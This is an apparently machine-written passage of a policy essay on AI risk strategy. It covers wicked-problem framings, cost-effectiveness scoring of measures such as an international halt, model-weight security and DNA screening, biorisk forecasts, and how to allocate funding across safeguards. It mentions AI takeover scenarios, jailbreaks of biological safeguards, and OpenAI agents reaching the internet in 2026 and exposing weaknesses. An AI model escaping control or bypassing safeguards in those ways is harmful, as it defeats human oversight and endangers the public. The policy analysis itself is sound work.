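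In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) argues that AI presents several super wicked problems at once. The largest is how to develop AGI safely, followed by mass job losses and the military use of AI. Smaller problems, such as holding algorithms accountable, are wicked but not super wicked. The larger problems can also make one another worse. For example, unemployment might help elect populists who abandon agreements on AI safety, and tiny military drones might be used to spy on AI projects.

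Gruetzemacher lists Rittel and Webber's ten properties without testing AI against them, but applies all four marks to each of the three larger problems. The evidence is strongest for the lack of a central authority, because in 2018 no intergovernmental body was dedicated to making AGI safe. It is weakest for the claim that time is short, because the survey Gruetzemacher cites found only that most experts expected AGI within 100 years. The case is stronger now that some researchers think a takeover is possible within a year. Gruetzemacher mostly asserts the claim that people are unlikely to delay the benefits of AI for the sake of the long term.

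Gruetzemacher also suggests that the links between the problems might make AGI "super, super wicked", but admits that the name may not matter. The examples show that one problem can make another worse, but not that people have to solve them together. A flood can spread cholera, but engineers can build a levee without waiting for a vaccine.

Gruetzemacher's claim that everyone benefits from cooperating on climate change but not on AI is also doubtful. A country can gain by burning coal while others cut their emissions. And if superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, every country would gain from cooperating to prevent it.

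### What the critics say

Arrhenius and Roussos doubt that the concept of a wicked problem is useful at all. Five of the ten properties seem to them to occur in every public policy problem: disputed formulations, solutions that are good or bad rather than true or false, no final test, no complete list of solutions, and links to other problems. Setting a school budget, for example, has all five. AI risk clearly has eight of the ten properties, but only three remain once these five are excluded. One of the three is that the planner has no right to be wrong, which Arrhenius and Roussos regard as only a reminder that policies have ethical consequences.

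They also argue that Rittel and Webber misunderstood science. Natural scientists often face vague problems with no clear test of a solution, and social scientists are better at testing policies than Rittel and Webber allowed in 1973. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, for example, won the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. Rittel and Webber said that every motorway is unique, but so is every patient, and doctors still learn from one patient how to treat the next.

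This second objection works against much of what people say about AI. A government could compare two ways of retraining workers, or two systems for reporting accidents, and keep the better one. The objection is weaker for an AI takeover, because nobody could repeat one to find out which safeguard would have prevented it.

Other evidence also suggests people use the word "wicked" too freely. In a survey for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, policy experts thought few problems, if any, had all the attributes of wickedness. It may still be worth checking AI risk for each attribute separately.

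Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept for a different reason. They see what people call wickedness as mainly political distance between the people trying to define a problem. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, add that the same problem can look hopeless at one time and orderly at another, as knowledge improves or power shifts. They classify problems by how certain people are about the facts and how much they agree on values.

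That distinction is more useful for AI than calling the problem wicked or tame. Almost everyone wants to prevent a takeover, but nobody is sure how, so research could help a great deal. People disagree about who should control powerful AI because their interests and values conflict, and research alone will not resolve that. Hoppe and Turnbull also warn that powerful groups sometimes present a disputed problem as settled. A company that described AI risk purely as an engineering problem would be doing this, because it would leave out the question of who should hold power.

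Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, keep the term "wicked" but treat wickedness as a matter of degree. A 2021 summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), also titled *Wicked and less wicked problems*, describes their grid of nine problem types. One axis is whether decision-makers understand both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The other is whether knowledge and interests are divided among the people involved. Securing model weights belongs near the tame corner and AI risk as a whole near the wicked one. Alford and Head also think that demanding a "solution" to a wicked problem sets an impossible standard, and that people should aim for progress instead.

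Their approach is the most defensible for AI, with one reservation. Progress is a reasonable standard for harms that come in degrees, such as fraud or unemployment. It is less reassuring for extinction, because reducing the chance from 40% to 30% would be progress but still leave a terrible risk.

### Why a wicked problem can have a dominant lever

Climate change is the standard example of a super wicked problem, even though one measure, cutting carbon dioxide emissions, would address most of it. Wickedness and the lack of such a measure can therefore each occur without the other.

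| | Has a dominant lever | Has no dominant lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Wicked** | Climate change; AI risk, if a halt would remove most of it | Street crime; AI risk, if each route to catastrophe needs its own remedy |
| **Tame** | Scurvy, which vitamin C prevents | Keeping an airliner safe, which depends on thousands of parts and procedures |

A problem can have one of these properties without the other. Whether a lever is dominant depends on what causes the harm, while most of the marks of wickedness concern how people define a problem, judge solutions and organise themselves to act. For example, governments may argue for decades about who should cut emissions, but their disagreement does not change how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes.

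A critic of a halt therefore has to show that it would leave most of the danger in place, or that safeguards could remove most of it without one. Pointing out that AI risk is a wicked problem does not show either. The Hartwell Paper's argument against building climate policy around emissions cuts had a similar weakness, because the political difficulty of cutting emissions does not change what warms the planet. Finding a single measure that would remove most of the risk from AI would not make the problem tame either. Governments have known for decades that carbon dioxide is the main gas to cut, and emissions are still at a record high.

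Wickedness does make it harder to identify a single measure that would remove most of the risk when people disagree about which harms to count. Stopping the training of more capable models might remove most of the risk for someone worried about a takeover, but very little for someone worried about governments using existing models for surveillance. This is less of a problem in climate policy. People disagree about who should pay and how much warming is tolerable, but the harms they argue about mostly come from the same warming.

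### Splitting off the tractable parts

A planner can accept that AI risk is a wicked problem without treating every part of it as one. Securing model weights is one part that people can work on separately, and companies can make progress on it while governments still disagree about a halt.

Different parts of AI risk also need different kinds of work. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarises a framework that separates the complexity of a system from the divisions among the people involved. Where the system is complex, governments need better analysis and must keep adjusting their policies. Where people are divided, they need trust and a process that includes the people affected. For example, more computer modelling would not settle who should control superintelligence, and a public consultation would not find a flaw in a model's training.

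The systems theorist Russell Ackoff, whom Gruetzemacher cites, called tangled problems "messes" and warned that solving their parts independently could make the whole worse. For example, strict security for model weights might keep out independent researchers as well as thieves and give a few companies more power. A planner could reduce both effects by giving approved outsiders supervised access. Gruetzemacher also advises against spending resources on a perfect solution where an adequate one will do, which leaves more for the parts that affect everything else.

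### Why trial and error is dangerous here

Small, reversible steps are the usual answer to a problem that nobody fully understands. A company can first run a new model on its own servers for a few customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which it could not do after publishing the weights. A government can give a new rule an expiry date, so that legislators have to look at the results before they renew it.

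Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still correct them, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust it with superintelligence. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that its agents exposed in 2026, which was possible because people could still stop the agents.

A record of success is less informative than it looks. Suppose each new generation of models independently carries a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A developer with ten successes might therefore have run about a 40% risk of disaster without seeing any sign of it. Near misses are valuable because they may be the only warning before an irreversible failure.

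Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a government delays regulation until it has better evidence, companies may publish dangerous model weights in the meantime. Planners should compare what each option, including doing nothing, would make impossible later.

### Policies that entrench themselves

Levin and colleagues recommend a different method, "applied forward reasoning". An analyst starts with a possible policy and works out how people might react to it over time, looking for small measures that could grow. They suggest asking what would make the policy hard to reverse from the start, what would strengthen support for it over time, and what would bring more people under it. They consider immediate durability useful but optional, and the other two essential.

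Their best example is American health insurance, where the process happened by accident. In the 1930s, the US government exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, and workers without it wanted what others had. Blue Cross membership grew from 600,000 in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. Each step made it harder to introduce universal public insurance. The case shows that this process can be powerful and can entrench an arrangement many people later regret.

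Benjamin Cashore, one of Levin's co-authors, looks for ways to start such a process deliberately. An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) gives the example of issuing more licences to hunt moose, which would help forests store more carbon. Businesses would grow up around the hunting and resist any attempt to end it.

A comparable policy for AI might begin with a government buying AI services only from companies that secure their model weights to a certain standard. Companies that had paid for this security would want their rivals to bear the same cost, so they might join safety campaigners in asking for a law that covers everyone. Levin and colleagues call this a "Bootlegger–Baptist" coalition, a term for allies who want the same rule for different reasons.

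They also warn against policies whose first beneficiaries have a reason to keep others out. A club of countries that shared a fixed supply of AI chips would have this flaw, because each new member would leave fewer chips for the rest.

Entrenching a policy seems to conflict with taking reversible steps, and the conflict is serious for AI because a law that permanently fixed a threshold for training compute would become outdated as algorithms improved. Levin and colleagues distinguish a policy's goals from its instruments and its detailed settings, which officials can change most easily. A government could use this distinction to avoid the conflict by entrenching companies' duty to report large training runs and inspectors' power to check them, while letting officials change the threshold every year.

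Time is a harder constraint. Levin and colleagues argue that sudden policies requiring everyone to change at once usually fail to win support, or provoke a backlash if they pass. MIRI's proposed treaty is close to that kind of policy. But Levin and colleagues also say a gradual policy has to work before time runs out, and Blue Cross took eight years to reach 15 million members. If superintelligence is two years away, a coalition growing at that pace will be too late unless something else delays development.

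Some measures also work better than others when participants join gradually. A security standard that covers half the leading companies protects their models from the start, but a halt that covers half of them may achieve little until the others join.

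## Estimating what each intervention would achieve, at what cost and how soon

A government choosing between a treaty, a security standard and a vaccine programme needs to know how much risk each would remove, what it would cost and when it would start to work. Almost no comparable estimates exist. Even the Delphi survey of 272 experts did not cover how hard each risk would be to reduce. Planners can start from good lists of options, but most of their estimates for each option will be judgements.

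### Building the list

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research groups issued between 2023 and 2025. It sorts all but 16 of the measures into four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
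| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |

Only nine of the 831 measures concern model alignment, and eight concern staged deployment, in which a company first releases a model to a few users. As with the MIT database of risks, these counts are weak evidence of importance, partly because 373 of the measures come from two government documents, one American and one British. Saeri and colleagues did not assess how well any measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with others.

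The frameworks mostly address companies that build or deploy AI. None of the 23 subcategories is for treaties, limits on chips, or stronger power grids and hospitals. A planner who considered only measures in the catalogue would exclude a halt without scoring it.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at how people responded to AI incidents. The researchers collected 9,705 news articles about incidents and used a language model to extract the responses, which it found in 6,893 of the articles. The model then gave each set of responses up to five labels. The researchers had to add nine subcategories to the original 23, for actions such as withdrawing a product, suing its maker, paying compensation and denying responsibility. About 40% of the 23,994 labels were in the new subcategories. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after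 an incident that cost it a $482 refund, and courts fined lawyers who had cited cases that chatbots had invented.

Framework writers evidently concentrate on prevention, while many of the responses that reach the news come after an incident and rely on courts, regulators and money. News reports probably understate prevention, though, because a lawsuit is more newsworthy than a security team stopping a theft. Despite their paper's title, Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure what works. Their categories include denial, which they concede limits a company's liability without correcting the harm. Past incidents also offer little guidance on responding to an AI takeover, since nobody has yet had to do so.

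Many entries in both catalogues are too vague to score. Saeri and colleagues found that writers use "red teaming", which usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for different activities done by different people. Nobody can estimate the effect of "more red teaming" until someone specifies it, for example as paying two outside teams to spend a month trying to get weapons advice from each new frontier model, with a regulator able to block the release. The estimate also has to compare the measure with what would happen without it. If companies would do half of this testing anyway, a law requiring it adds only the other half.

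### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Foundations often compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. People sometimes score these loosely from one to ten, but each has an exact meaning:

- **Scale** is the risk removed for each 1% of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources.

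Multiplied together, they give the marginal benefit of money, because the middle units cancel:

risk removed per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Suppose that completely preventing the theft of model weights would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, so solving each 1% of the problem lowers it by 0.02 points. Suppose also that 10% more money would solve another 1% of the problem, which makes tractability 0.1. If the world spends $200 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million increases resources by 0.5%. The extra million then removes 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001 percentage points of risk. If the world already spent $2 billion a year, the extra million would remove a tenth as much.

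Neglectedness matters because the first funding in a field usually goes to the best opportunities. It can also be misleading, because a field may be small when nobody has a good idea for it. A planner who has a specific proposal with a price can skip the formula and estimate the proposal's effect directly.

The formula's more serious flaw is that it scores each problem as if nothing else changed. Suppose that testing models and giving a regulator the power to block dangerous ones would remove 10 points of risk together, but nothing separately. A planner who scores each measure alone would give both zero and fund neither. If the planner instead assumes that the other measure is already in place, each gets 10, and the planner would expect the pair to remove 20 points rather than 10. Measures that depend on each other this heavily should get a single score.

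Substitutes cause the opposite error. If either of two measures would stop the same attack, each looks valuable when assessed alone, but the second adds little once the first is in place.

### Biological weapons, the best-quantified case

The most useful numbers found for any AI intervention come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then gave new estimates for various levels of AI ability, with and without two protective measures.

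One measure would require companies to keep the weights of frontier models private and install safeguards against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Under the other, major economies would require commercial suppliers that sell custom DNA to laboratories to check their customers and their orders. Stewart recounts in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that scientists used custom DNA in 2017 to recreate horsepox, a close relative of smallpox.

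| Scenario for 2028 | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both protective measures | 0.4% |

On these medians, the two measures together would cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives no separate figure for either measure.

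A funder who can afford only one of the two measures needs an estimate of what each would achieve alone. Suppose either one alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.6%, a drop of 0.65 percentage points, and introducing the other would remove only 0.2 points more. Adding the two separate estimates would give 1.3 points, more than the entire risk. The real figures could be quite different, for example if people could easily get round one of the measures.

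### How good the forecasts were

The forecasters have since made large errors in opposite directions. Most expected the AI abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median expert thought this ability would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. Williams and colleagues then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

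Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, while a related panel overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from the panel's 77 members before the results came in.

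| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction overall | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were nearly equal in size, these results amount to five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. The trial is still better evidence about practical help than a written test, because someone can answer questions about cell culture correctly and yet keep killing the cells. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts see this unwritten, hands-on knowledge as one reason a credible baseline is hard to set.

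After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change was small compared with the spread of the original forecasts, in which a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Anyone who uses the median to calculate a safeguard's benefit should repeat the calculation with 0.005% and 1%.

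### From epidemics to dollars

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts a monetary value on the risk from one kind of attack, in which a lone attacker or very small group releases a virus. The model has six inputs: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the remaining obstacles, the number who would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

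Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. In that scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. The US government values a life at about $8.75 million, so preventing those added deaths would be worth roughly $100 billion a year. A measure that prevented 1% of them would be worth about $1 billion a year.

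The estimate is again very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the chance of an epidemic. Eleven reviewers gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%. Righetti worked on the survey by Williams and colleagues and drew on it, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

Screening DNA orders looks cheap by comparison. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking that customers have a legitimate reason to buy gene-length sequences. At that rate, ten million checks would cost £9.5 million. The paper still names cost as a major barrier to adoption, perhaps because suppliers pay for the checks while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

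The benefit also does not rise steadily with spending. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. If so, raising the share from 20% to 40% achieves little by itself, and a planner who judged each extra dollar only by its immediate effect would never get to 80%. It is better to divide the whole programme's effect by its total cost.

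Screening could become less effective later. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that analysts are concerned AI could design dangerous sequences that match nothing on existing watchlists. Suppliers would then have to predict what a sequence does, in addition to comparing it with known pathogens.

### Judging research proposals

Research is harder to score than screening because nobody knows in advance whether it will produce anything. Funders usually ask experts to judge the proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could do this in *TASTE* (August 2026), using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled one as better. The best model agreed with the label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

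Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. For now, a funder has little reason to let a model choose between safety proposals, even if it does very well at mathematics or programming.

The human figure is not very reassuring either, because a single reader would disagree with the label nearly a quarter of the time. Asking more people should help. If three reviewers each had a 77% chance of agreeing with the label and their errors were independent, the majority would agree with it 87% of the time. Reviewers who trained in the same field probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller. The labels are also only expert opinions, and a proposal that most experts like can still fail. The virologists' poor predictions of the laboratory trial show that expertise in a subject does not guarantee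 good forecasts about it.

### Adding lead time

Planners should also score each measure's lead time, the delay between deciding to act and getting the protection, because a measure that arrives after the catastrophe is useless. Lead times have varied greatly in past cases.

| Measure | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Nearly five years of talks, then two months from signing to taking effect |
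| Treaty | Kyoto Protocol | Over seven years from adoption to taking effect |
| Security upgrade | OpenAI's fixes after its agent reached the internet in 2026 | Less than two weeks |
| Research programme | Tracing the "circuits" inside neural networks | At least six years, with its value for safety still in dispute |
| Resilience measure | Better unemployment insurance and retraining | Years of legislation and administration |

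OpenAI was closing particular gaps. Protecting model weights from a determined state would probably take much longer, because it could require new hardware and buildings.

The circuits programme is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by studying its internal workings. Researchers set out the programme in 2020, and by 2024 they could extract recognisable concepts from models with billions of parameters. In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues were still asking in *Understanding AI from the Inside* whether such understanding makes models safer. They think it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses. AI may now speed up this kind of research, so these six years are not a reliable guide to how long the next programme would take.

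Even a simple rule can take decades. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that screening in the United States nevertheless remained largely voluntary, and that federal guidance appeared only twice in ten years. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening mandatory.

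Recent forecasts leave much less time than that. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that its authors all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

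These forecasts have moved in both directions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario, had recently shifted his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. They call this difference "of limited operational consequence". That is fair for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference matters a great deal to someone choosing what to prepare, because a programme that takes two years would be ready in time for 2030 but not for 2027.

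Planners can allow for this by multiplying a measure's effect by the chance that it is ready in time:

expected reduction = reduction if it works × chance it works × chance it is ready in time

Suppose a research programme would remove 10 points of risk but needs four years, and there is only a 20% chance of having that long. Its expected reduction is 2 points, even if it is certain to succeed given enough time. A security upgrade that would remove 4 points and has a 95% chance of being ready has an expected reduction of 3.8 points. If the chance of having four years rose to 50%, the research would have the larger expected reduction, at 5 points.

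This calculation is crude because risk does not arrive all at once. A retraining programme that opens after AI has automated many jobs can still help people, and partly finished security may stop some thieves. Powerful AI could also exist for some time before causing a catastrophe, or it might never cause one.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with quick actions and with investments that are useful on any timeline, such as officials who can evaluate AI systems. They also warn against giving short timelines too much weight, since hasty rules can entrench large companies and block defensive uses of AI. A planner should therefore give slow measures a lower score for arriving late, but not a score of zero based on a single forecast.

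### A worked example

The table below scores five interventions. **All its numbers are illustrative.** The assumed baseline, with none of the interventions in place, is a 20% chance over ten years of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people. "Chance it works" includes the chance that governments or companies adopt the measure and keep to it.

| Intervention | Reduction if it works (points) | Chance it works | Chance it is ready in time | Expected reduction (points) | Cost ($ billion) | Points per $1 billion |
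|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | 5–15 | 1–10% | 20–60% | 0.01–0.9 | 0.1–1 | 0.01–9 |
| Security for model weights | 0.5–2 | 40–80% | 50–90% | 0.1–1.4 | 1–5 | 0.02–1.4 |
| Alignment research | 2–10 | 5–30% | 20–60% | 0.02–1.8 | 1–5 | 0.004–1.8 |
| Mandatory DNA screening | 0.2–1 | 40–80% | 40–80% | 0.03–0.6 | 0.05–0.5 | 0.06–13 |
| Protective equipment and faster vaccines | 0.5–2 | 50–90% | 30–70% | 0.08–1.3 | 5–30 | 0.003–0.25 |

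The lowest expected reduction is the product of the three lowest inputs, and the highest is the product of the three highest. The last column shows the lowest reduction divided by the highest cost, and the highest reduction divided by the lowest cost. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best. A planner with more time could draw thousands of random values from each range and count how often one measure does better than another.

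The cost estimate for the halt includes only campaigning, negotiation and inspection. If it also included the benefits people would give up during the halt, the halt could be by far the most expensive measure.

These estimates are too uncertain to show whether a halt or DNA screening is the better use of money. The halt's score varies by a factor of 900. The chance that governments would adopt it and keep to it accounts for a factor of ten, and the size of its effect for only a factor of three. The estimate would therefore improve more from finding out what the American and Chinese governments would accept than from further argument about how dangerous superintelligence is.

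DNA screening removes more risk per dollar than equipment and vaccines over most of the range, but it can use at most $0.5 billion and remove at most 0.6 points. Equipment and vaccines might remove twice as much, so risk removed per dollar is not enough on its own to decide how much to spend.

The interventions also affect one another. If a halt gave alignment researchers several more years, their chance of being ready in time might rise from 20–60% to 60–90%. The expected reduction from their work would then rise from 0.02–1.8 points to 0.06–2.7. A planner would miss this gain by scoring the halt alone, or count it twice by crediting it to both the halt and the research.

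## Dividing resources among interventions

A funder who has scored several interventions can give all the money to the highest-scoring one or divide it among them. Dividing it is sometimes a mistake, even though it feels prudent. The better choice depends on how the risks combine and on how quickly each intervention runs out of good uses for money.

### Separate routes to catastrophe

Suppose people face three unrelated risks over the next decade: a 20% chance of losing control of AI, a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a war over AI. (These numbers are illustrative.) They come through safely only if they escape all three. If *r* is the probability of each catastrophe, the chance of survival is the product of (1 − *r*) over all of them:

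0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68.4%

Cutting the risk of losing control of AI from 20% to 15% raises the chance of survival by 4.3 percentage points. Eliminating the 5% risk of war raises it by only 3.6 points. The gains differ because averting one catastrophe helps only if neither of the others happens. The chance that at least one of the others happens is 28% when war is averted, compared with 14.5% when people keep control of AI.

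Cutting the largest risk by a point is therefore worth the most, but the advantage is small enough that a difference in price can outweigh it. In this example, a funder should remove the risk of war first if doing so costs less than about 84% of what the cut to the larger risk would cost.

Reducing one risk also raises the chance of survival more when the other risks are small. If the pandemic and the war each had a 50% chance, cutting the risk of losing control by five points would raise the chance of survival by only 1.25 points. This helps to explain why people who fear a takeover most want to concentrate on it. If the risk of a takeover is 95%, eliminating the pandemic risk adds about half a point to the chance of survival, compared with 9.3 points if the takeover risk is 2%. So if their estimate is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are consistent in giving little weight to other dangers.

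The product formula suits outcomes that can happen only once, such as extinction. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, a second one would add to the harm of the first, so a planner should add up the expected deaths. Cutting any of the risks by one percentage point would then reduce expected deaths by the same amount. The product formula also assumes that the risks are independent, but competition between AI developers could raise several of them together.

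### Successive safeguards

The arithmetic changes when several safeguards stand in the way of one catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail:

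*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. Suppose they are 20%, 50% and 10%, so that the risk of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk. Cuts of five percentage points, by contrast, have very different effects:

| Cut of five points | Risk of extinction afterwards |
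|---|---|
| *c* from 20% to 15% | 0.75% |
| *g* from 50% to 45% | 0.90% |
| *e* from 10% to 5% | 0.50% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to work out which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times. This is rarely one that is close to 100%. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to become global whatever anyone does. They would spend nothing on containing the damage and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

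The weak layer of defence differs from one AI risk to another. A virus made with AI help spreads from person to person, so health authorities have time to respond, and isolated communities might escape it. New shelters may add little, because submarine crews and isolated peoples are already cut off from other people. An AI system that set out to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans for survival, which makes resilience a poorer investment. Planners who fear that scenario should probably put most of their money into prevention, while those who fear a pandemic have good reason to fund prevention, response and resilience.

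Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not work out how to divide money between different risks. They also leave out how one layer can affect another. Travel restrictions, for instance, might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

### Why diminishing returns favour spreading

If each $1 million spent on a safeguard cuts its remaining chance of failure by a fixed percentage, a funder should give everything to the safeguard with the larger percentage, even though the safeguards' failure probabilities multiply. Suppose the percentage is 20% for safeguard A and 10% for safeguard B. A funder with $10 million who gives it all to A leaves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original risk. Giving $7 million to A and $3 million to B leaves 15%.

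Spreading becomes right when returns diminish. In a more realistic example, spending *x* million dollars on a safeguard multiplies its chance of failure by

(1 + *x*)^(−*a*)

where a larger exponent *a* means that money works better. Let *a* be 1 for safeguard A and 0.5 for safeguard B. The first million halves A's chance of failure, but the tenth cuts it by only 9%. The first million spent on B cuts its chance of failure by 29%, so at some point B becomes the better buy. The best split is the one at which the next dollar would do equally well in either place. If *x* goes to A and *y* to B, that means:

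1 ÷ (1 + *x*) = 0.5 ÷ (1 + *y*), with *x* + *y* = 10

The solution is $7 million for A and $3 million for B.

| Spending on A and B ($ million) | A's chance of failure, compared with before | B's chance of failure, compared with before | Share of the original risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1/11 | 1 | 1/11, or 9.1% |
| 7 and 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16, or 6.3% |
| 5 and 5 | 1/6 | 0.41 | 6.8% |
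| 0 and 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 30% |

An equal split does almost as well as the best split, whereas giving everything to B leaves nearly five times as much risk. A funder who does not know which safeguard is stronger therefore loses little by dividing the money about equally, and avoids a possible much larger loss from funding only the weaker one. Since most estimates of what AI interventions achieve are guesses, this may be the best practical argument for spreading money among them.

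The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With $1 million or less, the funder in this example should give everything to A, because the return on an extra dollar to A is still higher than the return on B's first dollar. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise recommend funding every layer only if the total budget is relatively large.

Spreading resources across interventions fails badly when each has to reach a certain size before it works, as may be true of DNA screening and a worldwide halt. If two programmes each need $6 million to work, a funder who splits $10 million evenly between them achieves nothing, but giving it all to one would achieve something.

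### How this differs from a portfolio of shares

People often justify a mixed set of interventions by comparing it to an investor's portfolio. Investors hold shares in many companies to reduce variance, which is how widely their returns could spread around the average. They accept a slightly lower average return to lower the chance of ruin, because losing half their savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help.

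A funder trying to prevent one catastrophe has no such reason to avoid variance. Suppose the risk is 20%. One programme will certainly cut it by 2 percentage points. Another is equally likely to cut it by 5 points or do nothing. The first leaves a risk of 18% and the second a risk of 17.5%, the average of 15% and 20%. The second programme is better, even though the money may well be wasted. Splitting the money between them would make the result less variable but would not make people any safer.

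Uncertainty can still justify splitting money between two projects when they are different ways of reaching the same goal. Suppose two approaches to alignment each have an independent 30% chance of working with normal funding, and doubling one's funding raises its chance to 40%. Funding both at the normal level gives a 51% chance that at least one works. The gain comes from diminishing returns, as it did with the safeguards. If both depend on the same mistaken idea, however, funding the second adds much less.

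The comparison with shares is also misleading because the return on an intervention can fall as its funding grows. An ordinary investor can buy more of a company's shares without making the company less profitable, while a research field with 50 good scientists may have little use for twice as much money until more are trained.

### One funder and the whole field

A small funder can help balance spending across the field without dividing its own money. Suppose others have already spent $8 million on safeguard A and $2 million on safeguard B, which is slightly too much on A. A newcomer with up to $1.5 million should give all of it to B, because B is underfunded, though it is the weaker safeguard, and a gift of that size would not overfund it. A newcomer with $3 million should give $2 million to B and $1 million to A, which brings the field to its best split, $9 million on A and $4 million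 on B. Small funders can therefore usually give to whatever has the largest funding gap, while large funders have to consider the balance of the whole field.

The same reasoning applies to people's careers. A biologist who knows how DNA suppliers work would probably achieve less by spending half the week on treaty law, even if the world needs more treaty lawyers.

Specialising in this way can go wrong if everyone finds the same gap. If ten newcomers each give $1.5 million to B without knowing about the others, B ends up with $17 million and A still has $8 million. Funders can avoid this by announcing their plans early or by giving in turn. But if they all rely on the same estimates, an error in those estimates will skew the whole field's spending in the same direction. Spending may be better balanced when funders disagree about a halt and each back what they believe in than when they all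 adopt a single ranking.

### Dividing a company's compute

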